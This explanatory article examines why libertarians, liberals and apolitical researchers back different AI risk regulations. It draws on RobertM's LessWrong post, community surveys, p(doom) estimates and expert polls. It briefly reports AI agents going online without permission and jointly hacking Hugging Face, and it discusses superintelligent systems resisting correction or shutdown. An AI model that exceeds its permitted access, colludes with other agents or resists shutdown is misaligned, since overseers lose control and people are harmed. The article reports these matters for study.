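# Political coalitions on AI safety: why libertarians, liberals and apolitical researchers back different regulatory measures

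## The question and its terms

AI risk regulation means legal limits or duties imposed on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent catastrophe, including human extinction. In the United States, it has support from people who agree on little else. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon appeared at the same Washington conference that month to call for significant restrictions on AI development. Computer scientists with no evident party allegiance also call for restrictions, as do some libertarians, who generally want government to do less.

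Libertarian support for AI regulation is puzzling because people who distrust government usually expect a new agency to shield established firms from competitors and hold back useful inventions. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, put the objection bluntly in a manifesto, writing that impeding AI in any way "is a form of murder", as reported in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*. Yet some people who share his enthusiasm for technology want governments to slow AI down or stop it. The measures they choose may depend on their politics, their estimate of the danger or the kind of work they do. Knowing which of these matters would help predict which laws could win a majority.

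### A 2023 attempt to sort the advocates

On 14 June 2023 RobertM, a developer and administrator of the web forum LessWrong, posted a short piece there called *Why libertarians are advocating for regulation on AI*. LessWrong is the main forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members were arguing about dangerous AI long before the public took an interest. RobertM, who counted himself among these libertarians, wrote for readers who could not see why people suspicious of government would turn to it for help. He answered that regulation tends to slow an industry down, and that a slower AI industry leaves more time to make the technology safe.

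Before arguing the point he divided the people who want regulation, and who want it because they fear extinction, into three groups:

- Non-libertarians. Most of those he knew in policy and communications were liberal, apolitical, or "not usefully described by a label like that".
- Libertarians. Some worked mainly on policy, but those he knew more often did technical work first and communications second.
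- Eliezer Yudkowsky, alone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades.

RobertM wrote that he could have grouped Yudkowsky with the libertarians, but treated him separately because he has a distinct and specific demand that people often misquote. Yudkowsky made that demand in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023, just after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He argued that the moratorium had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would have to track every specialised chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In RobertM's summary, the time gained would go to a crash programme for augmenting human intelligence, so that people could solve the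 technical problem before anyone built a dangerous system by accident.

RobertM thinks the non-libertarians among these advocates are probably the most numerous, though he attaches "wide error bars" to that. He also thinks libertarian advocates are more pessimistic about humanity's chances than the rest, a correlation he calls not especially strong. Both claims are best treated as a well-placed insider's hypotheses, because he based them on people he happened to know and not on a count. He is a software engineer at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, and the rationalist circles of the San Francisco Bay Area have a reputation for libertarian leanings. Someone who works there probably meets more libertarians, and more people who expect the worst, than a survey of American advocates would find. One reader also replied that the link with pessimism could be a selection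 effect, produced by looking only at people who already advocate regulation.

Other observers classify people differently. Texas Public Radio groups them by their attitude to AI, into factions that include accelerationists, "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethicists and the populist right. It has no heading for liberals or libertarians. It places Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good for humanity over the long term and has put a good deal of money into AI safety. Two informed sources, three years apart, therefore put the most famous advocate of a halt in different groups, so any claim about what libertarians want depends on who classified them.

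### What they fear, and p(doom)

Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well on its training tasks, not by writing it line by line, and whatever goals it ends up with are a product of that process. RobertM wrote in a forum comment that nobody can yet predict what goal a given training setup will produce, let alone aim for a particular one. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at every kind of thinking. If such a system's goals differed from those of its makers, it would have a reason to resist correction, because it could no longer pursue those goals if people switched it off or altered it. It might also succeed in resisting. The technical problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend is called alignment.

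Some people who worry about catastrophe also fear human misuse, such as a state or group turning a powerful system against everyone else. Sceptics reject one or another step in the argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, holds that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself. The discussion became less abstract in mid-2026, when, as Texas Public Radio recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had gone online without permission, and that OpenAI's agents had jointly hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Nobody died, and although the incidents show systems acting outside the limits their developers had set, they do not show that extinction is likely.

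People in this debate often summarise their view as p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term probably goes back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, and it reached newspapers in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. It is less precise than it looks because each speaker decides what counts as doom, and the definition can change the number a lot. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction as a result of building it at about 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many different outcomes.

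The figures also rest on different conditions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who funded much early AI safety work, would not put the risk below 10% or above 90%, but he was considering only AI takeover and assuming that very powerful AI arrived soon. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has given two figures together, above 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking everything into account, including what other people think. Critics add that quoting a p(doom) can signal membership of a circle that takes the subject seriously. The numbers still have some value, but a fair comparison of libertarian and liberal pessimism needs answers from both groups to the same question, which a collection of interview remarks does not provide.

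### The political labels

A libertarian holds that state coercion is presumptively wrong, or that it usually does more harm than good. RobertM treats these as separate beliefs. The rights-based (or deontological) libertarian objects that government intervention violates people's sovereignty over their own affairs, whatever good it might do. The outcome-based (or consequentialist) libertarian objects because interventions tend to have bad side effects, often worse than the problem. Many people hold both views to some degree. The difference matters for AI because evidence about consequences can persuade an outcome-based libertarian to accept a restriction, while a rights-based one also needs a reason to think that building the system wrongs somebody.

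Few libertarians want no state at all. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a writer on the American right claims to be a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" but regards the state as "a kind of tragic necessity". The essay also says that people use the rival term "classical liberal" to signal libertarian impulses while accepting that the state has a role in national defence, infrastructure and maintaining a stable environment for business.

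In American usage, a liberal is someone on the centre-left who is willing to use law and public agencies to correct markets. Being a liberal doesn't imply any particular view about whether AI could cause human extinction. Liberals can support regulating AI risk because they see AI as another industry, like chemicals or aircraft, whose products endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

Populists on the left and right see AI mainly as a conflict between ordinary people and a powerful industry. Texas Public Radio lists right-wing populists' concerns as job losses, the political power of technology companies, child safety and threats to traditional social and religious values. A populist who doesn't worry about human extinction may be just as willing to restrict the companies as one who does. Coalitions form when groups act together for a measure, whether or not they share reasons for it.

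"Apolitical" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because people use it in at least three senses. The first is having no political label: the person does not identify as liberal, conservative or libertarian, or holds views too mixed for any label to predict much. The second is working on technical questions, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Measuring that ability may not involve politics, but deciding how much of it is too much does. The third is avoiding partisan alliances as a tactic. An organisation that needs votes from both parties has good reason to keep quiet about its staff's opinions, which may be strong. A lifelong Democrat who tests models for a living and briefs Republican senators is apolitical in the second and third senses but still has a label. Here, an apolitical researcher is a technical or policy specialist who claims no political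 label, or whose label does not explain the measures they support.

The labels overlap. RobertM is a libertarian who does technical work, and Sanders combines a populist view of the industry with a liberal's readiness to use the state. The labels' meanings also vary by country. In much of Europe, "liberal" parties favour markets and a limited state, and Australia's Liberal Party is its main centre-right party. "Libertarian" began in nineteenth-century France as a word for left-wing anarchists, and it still suggests them in several European languages. Most of the evidence about the politics of AI risk comes from the United States, and findings about American liberals are weak evidence about people who call themselves liberals in Germany or Australia.

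### The measures in dispute

Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computation used to train them or by the developer's revenue. The proposals differ in who must act and whether they take effect before or after harm occurs.

| Measure | What it requires | Who must act | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishing safety plans, reporting serious incidents | Developers | Plans before, incident reports after |
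| Third-party evaluation | Testing of a model or audit of its developer by an outside body | Developers and outside evaluators | Mostly before |
| Licensing | Official permission to train or release a model | Developers apply, an agency decides | Before |
| Liability | Payment for harm caused; strict when no one need prove fault | Injured parties and courts | After, though the prospect can deter |
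| Compulsory insurance | Cover against large-scale harm as a condition of operating | Developers buy, insurers set the price | Premiums before, payment after |
| Halt | A ban on training above some threshold, for a fixed period or until a condition is met | A government bans, developers stop | Before |
| International treaty | Common limits across countries, with inspection | Governments | Before |

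The timing column matters more for AI than it would for most products. Liability works when someone survives to sue and the defendant can pay, and neither would be true after an extinction. One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for the risk in advance. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, So8res (2023) proposed premiums that would depend on a laboratory's behaviour and make recklessness unaffordable, but admitted that he did not expect any government to adopt the scheme.

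Disclosure is the lightest of the seven measures. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. How much they must report is not entirely certain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty depends on a single definition. Disclosure and outside testing are both limited because they only produce information, and someone else must have the power and the will to act on it.

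Licensing supplies that power. Support for a measure does not, however, reveal a person's politics, or even a sincere wish to see it enacted. Wheeler (2023) recounts that in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A company may ask for regulation because its leaders believe in it, or, as one reader of RobertM's post suggested, to gain credibility for later opposing a particular bill.

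A halt and a treaty are different measures, though they are often proposed together because a country that stops alone may fear that its rivals will carry on. One legislature can impose a halt within its own borders, but a treaty needs at least two governments and some way for each to check on the other. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that includes a halt, with the United States and China as the first signatories. The draft sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring and approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. By 2025 about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had exceeded 10²⁵, ten times the proposed ceiling. Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips or their equivalent, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware, would have to move them into monitored facilities. As a last resort, signatories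 could use targeted cyber or military force against a project to build superintelligence. This keeps the most disputed element of Yudkowsky's 2023 demand but puts it under review by a council of the member states. The longer proposal behind the summary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), judges that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but concedes that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

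## What surveys show about advocates' politics

There is no list of the people who want AI regulated to prevent catastrophe, so pollsters can't sample them at random. Volunteers and researchers have instead surveyed communities where many of them spend time, mainly LessWrong readers, effective altruists and alignment specialists. The results support RobertM's guess that most advocates are not libertarians. They also suggest why libertarians looked so prominent to him.

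### The LessWrong censuses

LessWrong readers have answered surveys about themselves at irregular intervals since 2009. Screwtape, a pseudonymous volunteer who organises rationalist meetups, runs the recent ones. He posts a link on the forum, asks people to share it, and leaves the form open to anyone for about a month. In 2023 his political question was "Which of these labels do you most identify with?", and in 2024 he added a preface conceding that no label describes a person completely.

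| Census | When people answered | Responses | Liberal | Libertarian | Social democrat | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Early 2023 | 186 | 27.3% | 33.9% | 16.4% | 3 people |
| 2023 | December 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 25.2% | 22.3% | 10 people |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 27.5% | 17.8% | 13 people |

Not everyone answered the political question, so the percentages rest on 165, 493 and 258 people respectively.

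Libertarians were the largest political group among LessWrong's readers only in the 2022 census, which Screwtape published in March 2023 as *2022 Survey Results*. That was still the latest count when RobertM, who worked at LessWrong, wrote his post three months later, so he had good reason to think of libertarians as a big part of the community.

Screwtape attributed the libertarians' lead over liberals in 2022 to his questionnaire. It let people who chose "Other" write in an answer, and he suspected that this had drawn votes away from the standard labels. When he removed the write-in option in 2023, liberals came first, and he took that as confirmation. But only ten people used the write-in in 2022, and libertarians led liberals by eleven, so they would still have been ahead if all ten had been liberals. Chance is at least as good an explanation. Even in a random sample of 165 people, the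 libertarian share would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and this sample was not random.

These censuses suggest that between a quarter and a third of the people who answer them call themselves libertarian. The drop from 34% to 25% and the small rise in 2024 are not good evidence that libertarians left and then returned. Liberals and social democrats together outnumbered libertarians in all three years, by about two to one in the last two.

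Screwtape opened another census on 7 December 2025 and hoped to publish an analysis in January 2026 (*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, 2025). LessWrong's index, *Surveys*, listed no results as of June 2026, so the December 2024 figures, which he published on 14 March 2025, are the newest in the series.

### Effective altruists and alignment researchers

Effective altruists are further to the left and much less libertarian. In the 2024 survey of the movement, which had 2,078 respondents, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right. Another 7.3% chose "libertarian", which respondents could pick instead of a position on the left–right scale. The libertarian share was higher in the mid-2010s but has hardly changed for several years.

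The organisers say they cannot tell how well the respondents represent the movement, because nobody knows its composition. Participation had also fallen by about 40% since 2022. One reader wondered whether leftists had quit the movement after its scandals, so the organisers followed individuals from one survey to the next. People on the left had not dropped out at an unusual rate, but people right of centre had, with 67 of 79 missing in 2024, although that group is too small to say much. More than a quarter of those who had called themselves "left" in 2022 and answered again had moved to "centre-left", so some of the change between surveys comes from the same people choosing a milder label.

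In spring 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed people closer to AI risk work, with one questionnaire for technical alignment researchers and another for effective altruists outside that field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 researchers, recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong, with a promised $40 donation to charity for each eligible respondent. The sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, which makes this the sample that most resembles the advocates.

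About 55% of the researchers called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative. Around 50 people, or two in five, were neither. They included people with various other views and many who wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped under "Other". This group is the best evidence for RobertM's claim that many advocates he knew fitted no label well. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that, of the roughly 250 effective altruists who filled in the other questionnaire, about 80% were progressive and two were conservative.

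The exact size of the researcher sample is a little unclear. The company donated $3,720, which at $40 for each eligible respondent implies 93 eligible respondents, not 125. Berg and colleagues kept everyone in their analysis and reported that stricter inclusion rules did not change the main results.

The company also gave both groups a standard questionnaire on moral values and scored the answers for traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Neither group placed much value on tradition. Liberty scores formed a rough bell curve, but the alignment researchers leaned towards liberty and the effective altruists leaned away from it. This difference fits the surveys that ask people to choose a political label, in which LessWrong readers are several times more likely than effective altruists to choose "libertarian".

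AE Studio considered two explanations for the bell curve. Liberty might be irrelevant to what these communities care about, or they might not have thought enough about how it relates to their work. The company favoured the second explanation. But an ordinary mixture of people could also produce a bell curve, so the shape is weak evidence for either. Valuing liberty also doesn't make someone a libertarian, since a liberal who wants the law to protect workers from their employers may value it just as highly.

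Berg and colleagues' 55% is close to the combined share of liberals and social democrats in the last two LessWrong censuses, which was 54% or 55% each time. This match is only limited confirmation, because the company also found its respondents on LessWrong.

### Astral Codex Ten

The largest of these surveys was run by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander has been a central figure among rationalists for more than a decade. He collected 5,975 responses around the start of 2025. In *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), the political result he highlighted was a rise in the share of readers with a favourable view of Donald Trump, from 4.3% to 7.4% in a year. He left some political answers out of the public dataset because people might get into trouble for answering honestly.

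The Trump figure shows that few of these readers belong to the populist right, but it doesn't distinguish liberals from libertarians, who may dislike Trump for different reasons. The readers are also only loosely a rationalist group, since about 13% identified as rationalists outright and another 44% answered "sorta".

Another of Alexander's results bears more directly on RobertM's method of thinking about the people he knew. Alexander's comment section had given him the impression that his readers wanted harsh punishment for crime, but in the survey, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. Effective altruists misjudged one another in a similar way when AE Studio asked them how promising they found various causes. They rated work on AI and other existential risks at 3.84 on a five-point scale, but guessed that their fellow effective altruists would rate it at 4.43. People can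 spend years in a community and still mistake the views of its most vocal members for those of the rest, so libertarians who write often about AI could easily seem more numerous than they are.

### Are libertarians over-represented?

Libertarians are almost certainly more common on LessWrong than among Americans overall. To match the site's censuses, at least one American in four would have to choose "libertarian" as a first label. The Libertarian Party's best result in a presidential election, in 2016, was a little over 3% of the vote. Many libertarians support one of the two main parties or don't vote, but the party's vote share would have to understate libertarian opinion about eightfold to close that gap. The 7.3% figure for effective altruists doesn't support the same conclusion, because it could be near the national share or even below it, depending on how a pollster words the question.

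The shortage of conservatives is easier to establish. Conservatives were 5% of respondents in the 2024 LessWrong census, where libertarians outnumbered them by more than five to one, and about 3% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey. Using a November 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) classified 21% of American adults as "right anchors", one of two highly ideological and overwhelmingly Republican groups. If right anchors count as conservatives, libertarians could not outnumber conservatives five to one in the whole country, because five times 21% is more than 100%.

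Other people who work with computers are a fairer comparison than the general population, because 58% of respondents to the 2024 census worked or studied in computing, 92% were male at birth and the average age was 32. *Why AI is so alert to racism*, from Sweden's Institute for Future Studies, summarises research by the institute's Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling on the politics of American tech workers. They found that tech workers sympathise with the left more strongly than employees in any other industry, and cited the workers' disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020. They also found strong anti-establishment feeling among the workers, whose bosses were significantly more conservative.

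Given that background, the progressive majority among alignment researchers is unsurprising. Much of it probably reflects the politics of their profession and has little to do with AI risk. The large libertarian minority on LessWrong is harder to explain this way, because the tech workers' most distinctive trait was enthusiasm for the left. The comparison is rough, since the summary contains no percentages and anti-establishment feeling could appeal to a libertarian as much as to a Sanders voter.

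Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025) tries to compare Alexander's readers with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running national study of American adults. The attempt mostly shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. To compare political leanings, Screwtape had to convert a ten-point scale into a seven-point one, using a method he called statistically unsound. Alexander's readers also appeared less worried about AI than the general public, but Screwtape noticed that the national survey had asked about AI taking jobs, while Alexander had asked about existential risk.

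Political donation records would be a better test of the politics of AI companies' staff, since nobody can skew them by declining to answer a survey. American campaigns must report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. These records would still miss employees barred from donating as foreign nationals, and they would be a better measure of party loyalty than of libertarian beliefs.

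### What one label hides

A respondent who picks "libertarian" from a list reveals very little about their views on particular laws. In the 2022 census, where a third of respondents picked it, Screwtape also asked for views on single issues on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer was 2.7 on taxes and 2.8 on the minimum wage, where 1 meant lower and 5 meant higher, so both were only slightly on the libertarian side of neutral. Support averaged 3.7 for a basic income and 4.1 for open immigration. These averages cover every respondent, so they do not show what the libertarians thought. Judging by the averages, the readership as a whole likes markets and personal freedom without much hostility to redistribution.

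Party affiliation follows a similar pattern. *2022 Survey Results* contains two conflicting tables for Americans. Both list 36 Democrats, but one lists two Republicans and the other lists seven. The fuller table lists one member or supporter of the Libertarian Party.

In 2024 Screwtape asked whether power should be more centralised or more dispersed. Of those who answered, 61% chose one of the two options on the dispersed side and 8% chose the centralised side. Nearly twice as many people chose the dispersed side as called themselves libertarian, so distrust of concentrated power evidently extends well beyond libertarians. These answers don't show what respondents would want done about AI. Someone who fears concentrated power might object to a federal licensing agency, or might see a handful of AI companies as the greater threat and want the agency to restrain them.

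The 2024 census also bears on the difference between rights-based and outcome-based libertarians. Of the 267 people who answered a question on moral philosophy, 165 leaned towards consequentialism and only 21 towards deontology, so at least 50 of the census's 71 libertarians must have picked another philosophy or skipped the question. A person's moral philosophy may not match their reasons for distrusting government, but most libertarians in this community seem open to arguments about consequences.

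The political labels are also ambiguous. When Screwtape let people describe their politics in their own words in 2024, "classical liberal" was a common answer, and a classical liberal choosing from the list could reasonably have picked either "liberal" or "libertarian". About half of the respondents lived outside the United States, where both terms may have other meanings. The surveys of effective altruists have the same problem. In 2022, at least about 35% of respondents chose "left" in every country with a large number of effective altruists, but a Swede and a Texan who both chose it may disagree about most of what governments should do.

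Few of these people are indifferent to politics. On a five-point scale of political interest, 6% of the 2024 respondents chose the lowest score and 47% chose one of the top two. More than three-quarters had voted in their country's last national election. Indifference is therefore probably not the usual reason alignment researchers decline a political label.

### Who the samples leave out

Most people who read about AI risk do not campaign about it. In the 2024 census, only 24% said without qualification that they belonged to the AI alignment community, while 47% said they did not, and 15% worked or studied in AI. Screwtape did not ask about regulating AI, so the results don't show whether the libertarians in the sample favour it, though some surely oppose it. If libertarian readers are less likely than liberal ones to want new laws, 27.5% overstates the libertarian share of advocates. Effective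 altruists are an imperfect stand-in for advocates too, since those in AE Studio's survey considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk.

Respondents also choose whether to take part. More than 3,000 people took the LessWrong survey in 2016, but only 279 did in 2024, and those who remain are unusually committed. More than a quarter of them had written a post that the site's moderators promoted to the front page, which Screwtape attributed to who takes the survey. The effective altruism survey probably misses less engaged members as well. It is unknown whether enthusiasts are more or less libertarian than casual readers, and recruiting a larger sample in the same way would not answer the question.

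The biggest omission in these surveys is the labour unions, churches and populist groups that came to the issue later and now press for limits on AI. A coalition that includes Sanders and Bannon has supporters who have never visited LessWrong and would not identify with any of the political labels on its list. These newcomers have probably lowered the libertarian share of advocates and raised the conservative share, since the earlier groups had so few conservatives. The finding of four conservatives among 125 alignment researchers describes a small technical profession in 2024, so it is a poor guide to which advocates will turn up at a state legislature in 2026.

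## Whether pessimism about AI goes with political views

One of RobertM's readers pointed out that the impression that libertarian advocates are more pessimistic than the rest may be a selection effect. RobertM considered only people who already advocate regulation, which alone could produce the pattern even if libertarians in general were no more pessimistic than anyone else.

The reader called this Berkson's bias. In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson showed that two unrelated illnesses can appear connected if a researcher studies only hospital patients, because a patient without one illness usually has some other reason for being in hospital. Similarly, fear of AI and comfort with government can each lead someone to advocate regulation, so an advocate who is not very comfortable with government is probably very afraid of AI.

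### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 libertarians have the same spread of opinion about the danger. In each group, 500 people put p(doom) at 5%, 300 at 20% and 200 at 60%, for an average of 20.5%. Suppose also that liberals advocate regulation if their p(doom) is at least 10%, while libertarians do so only if theirs is at least 50%.

| p(doom) | People in each group | Liberals advocate? | Libertarians advocate? |
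|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | No | No |
| 20% | 300 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total advocates** | | 500 | 200 |
| **Advocates' average p(doom)** | | 36% | 60% |

Someone who met only the advocates would find the libertarians fewer and much more pessimistic. RobertM described a milder version of this pattern, with libertarians probably fewer and somewhat more pessimistic. In the example, both differences come from the thresholds for advocating regulation. The 300 libertarians who put the risk at 20% are as worried as their liberal counterparts, but they don't advocate regulation, so this observer would not meet them.

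Libertarians might need a higher p(doom) than liberals to support a rule, because they may expect regulation to do more harm. Suppose people support a rule when they expect it to prevent more harm than it causes. The harm prevented grows in proportion to p(doom), so someone who expects the rule to cause more harm needs a proportionally higher p(doom). To take invented numbers, if a liberal's threshold were 10%, a libertarian who expected five times as much harm from the rule would have a threshold of 50%.

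Among the people in the example who don't advocate regulation, the 500 liberals all put p(doom) at 5%, while the 800 libertarians average 10.6% because they include the 300 moderately worried people who held back. Libertarians therefore look more pessimistic both among advocates and among non-advocates, although the two full groups are identical. Anyone who checked RobertM's claim by looking only at non-advocates would seem to confirm it.

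### RobertM's answer and how to test it

RobertM agreed that selection was a "plausible contributor". He later added that he thought the pattern also held when comparing the optimism of people across the field by their politics, whether or not they called for regulation. This comparison is better because it includes non-advocates, but it still relies on his impressions of people he knew. The field is also a selected group, since most people start working on AI risk because they worry about it. If libertarians need more worry than liberals before they join a field where many colleagues want new laws, the same bias could arise when people decide whether to join.

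A proper test would survey a large group of people not recruited for their advocacy. It would ask each of them how likely they think the same clearly worded disaster is, how they label their politics, and whether they support a particular regulation. If libertarians and liberals differ only in how much risk they think justifies regulation, they will give similar probabilities overall and disagree about the regulation mainly in the middle of the range, where liberals who see a 20% risk support it and libertarians who see the same risk oppose it. If libertarians are more pessimistic, their probabilities will be higher across the whole sample. Both explanations could be partly true, and the same data would show how much each contributes.

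The nearest thing to such a dataset may be Scott Alexander's reader survey, which asked about existential risk from AI. He posted the answers of about 5,500 people on Astral Codex Ten as a downloadable spreadsheet. He removed some political questions from the public file but offered fuller data to people who emailed him with a good reason. If one respondent in ten were a libertarian, the file would contain about 550 libertarians, more than twice as many as the last three LessWrong censuses combined. These readers are unusual in that they follow a blog that often discusses dangerous AI, but Alexander did not select them for wanting regulation.

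### Other reasons for a link

Even if the difference in pessimism is real, politics might not be the cause. The libertarians RobertM knew did more technical work than the other advocates, so the difference he noticed may have come from their jobs. Someone who spends years trying to control what a model learns, with little success, might reasonably become more pessimistic than someone who spends those years meeting sympathetic legislators. A researcher would have to compare libertarians and liberals who do the same work to separate the two explanations.

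The circle in which people learned about AI risk could also influence their p(doom), since few people work out an estimate entirely on their own. A reader who first met the arguments in Yudkowsky's writing learned them from one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, probably on LessWrong, where libertarians are several times more common than among effective altruists. Libertarian politics and a high p(doom) could both be common in that circle without either causing the other.

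Opinions about government might link politics to pessimism more directly. A person's p(doom) depends partly on whether they expect a competent agency to prevent disaster. A liberal who expects regulation to work should therefore give a lower number than a libertarian who agrees on every technical question but expects it to fail. A pollster could test this by also asking everyone for a probability that assumes governments do nothing. If the gap between the two groups were smaller on that question, distrust of government would account for part of the original gap.

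### What separates worried experts from sceptics

The best evidence on jobs and circles comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

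| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
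| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that an off switch would work and that others exaggerated the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than software, and favoured caution.

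The three professions differed little on whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differed much more on whether people could switch such a system off and whether AGI is close enough to matter. An academic sceptic may therefore accept that advanced systems will develop this drive, but still think that there is plenty of time and that people could switch them off.

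Sceptics may still think catastrophic risks deserve attention. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue the same few sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. This idea is central to the case for worrying about AI, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concluded that advocates should explain the basic concepts better. However, lack of concern could instead cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the subject implausible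 have little reason to read about it.

These results don't support the idea that technical work by itself makes people pessimistic. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning and were less likely to be engineers, and industry professionals were the most likely to call the risks overstated. The results fit better with the idea that a person's circle influences their views, since the worried respondents stood out for knowing one particular literature. Most of the safety researchers had also come through a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, with which Field was affiliated. There were only about ten of them, so their averages are weak evidence about safety researchers elsewhere. Field compared people by profession, not politics, so we can't tell from his data whether libertarians in any of these jobs are more pessimistic than their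 colleagues.

### Does fear or ideology predict support for rules?

Either pessimism or politics could determine who supports regulation, even if the two were unrelated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested both in December 2025 on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so that they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

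Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This effect was roughly four times that of having governments write the rules or making the rules international. The preference for safety was 17 points in the United States and over 20 in Germany and the United Kingdom, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. It was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly.

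Left–right ideology made no such difference. The researchers predicted before the survey that people on the left would prefer government rules to industry rules more strongly than people on the right would, but they found only a modest gap. They measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities. This measure is more useful than party membership for studying libertarians, because someone who favours private ownership and a small state would score on the right. But it can't distinguish libertarians from other economic conservatives.

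Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a seven-point scale. After they adjusted for country, age, education and other traits, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored about 0.6 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People on the left scored 0.13 points higher than people on the right, and neither group differed measurably from the centre.

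Having a high income, being well educated and being over 65 were each associated with about as large an increase in support for regulation as perceived risk was. Support did not rise steadily with perceived risk, since people in the middle of the risk scale were slightly less keen on regulation than the optimists. The simple correlation between perceived risk and support was only 0.11, where 1 would mean that they always moved together.

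People who trusted their government less tended to see AI as riskier (a correlation of -0.26), which bears on the idea that distrust of government raises p(doom). The correlation was -0.37 for trust in technology companies and 0.10 for economic ideology, with people on the right seeing slightly more risk. Trust in government also had no clear effect on whether people thought AI needed regulation, after controlling for their other traits. So people who distrust the state seem to worry more about AI without being noticeably less willing to have rules for it, which would make libertarian support for regulation less surprising. But these correlations pool seven countries, so they could partly reflect differences between, for example, Chinese and American respondents. The experiment also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people may reason differently about extinction.

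### Why politicians can agree about risk and disagree about rules

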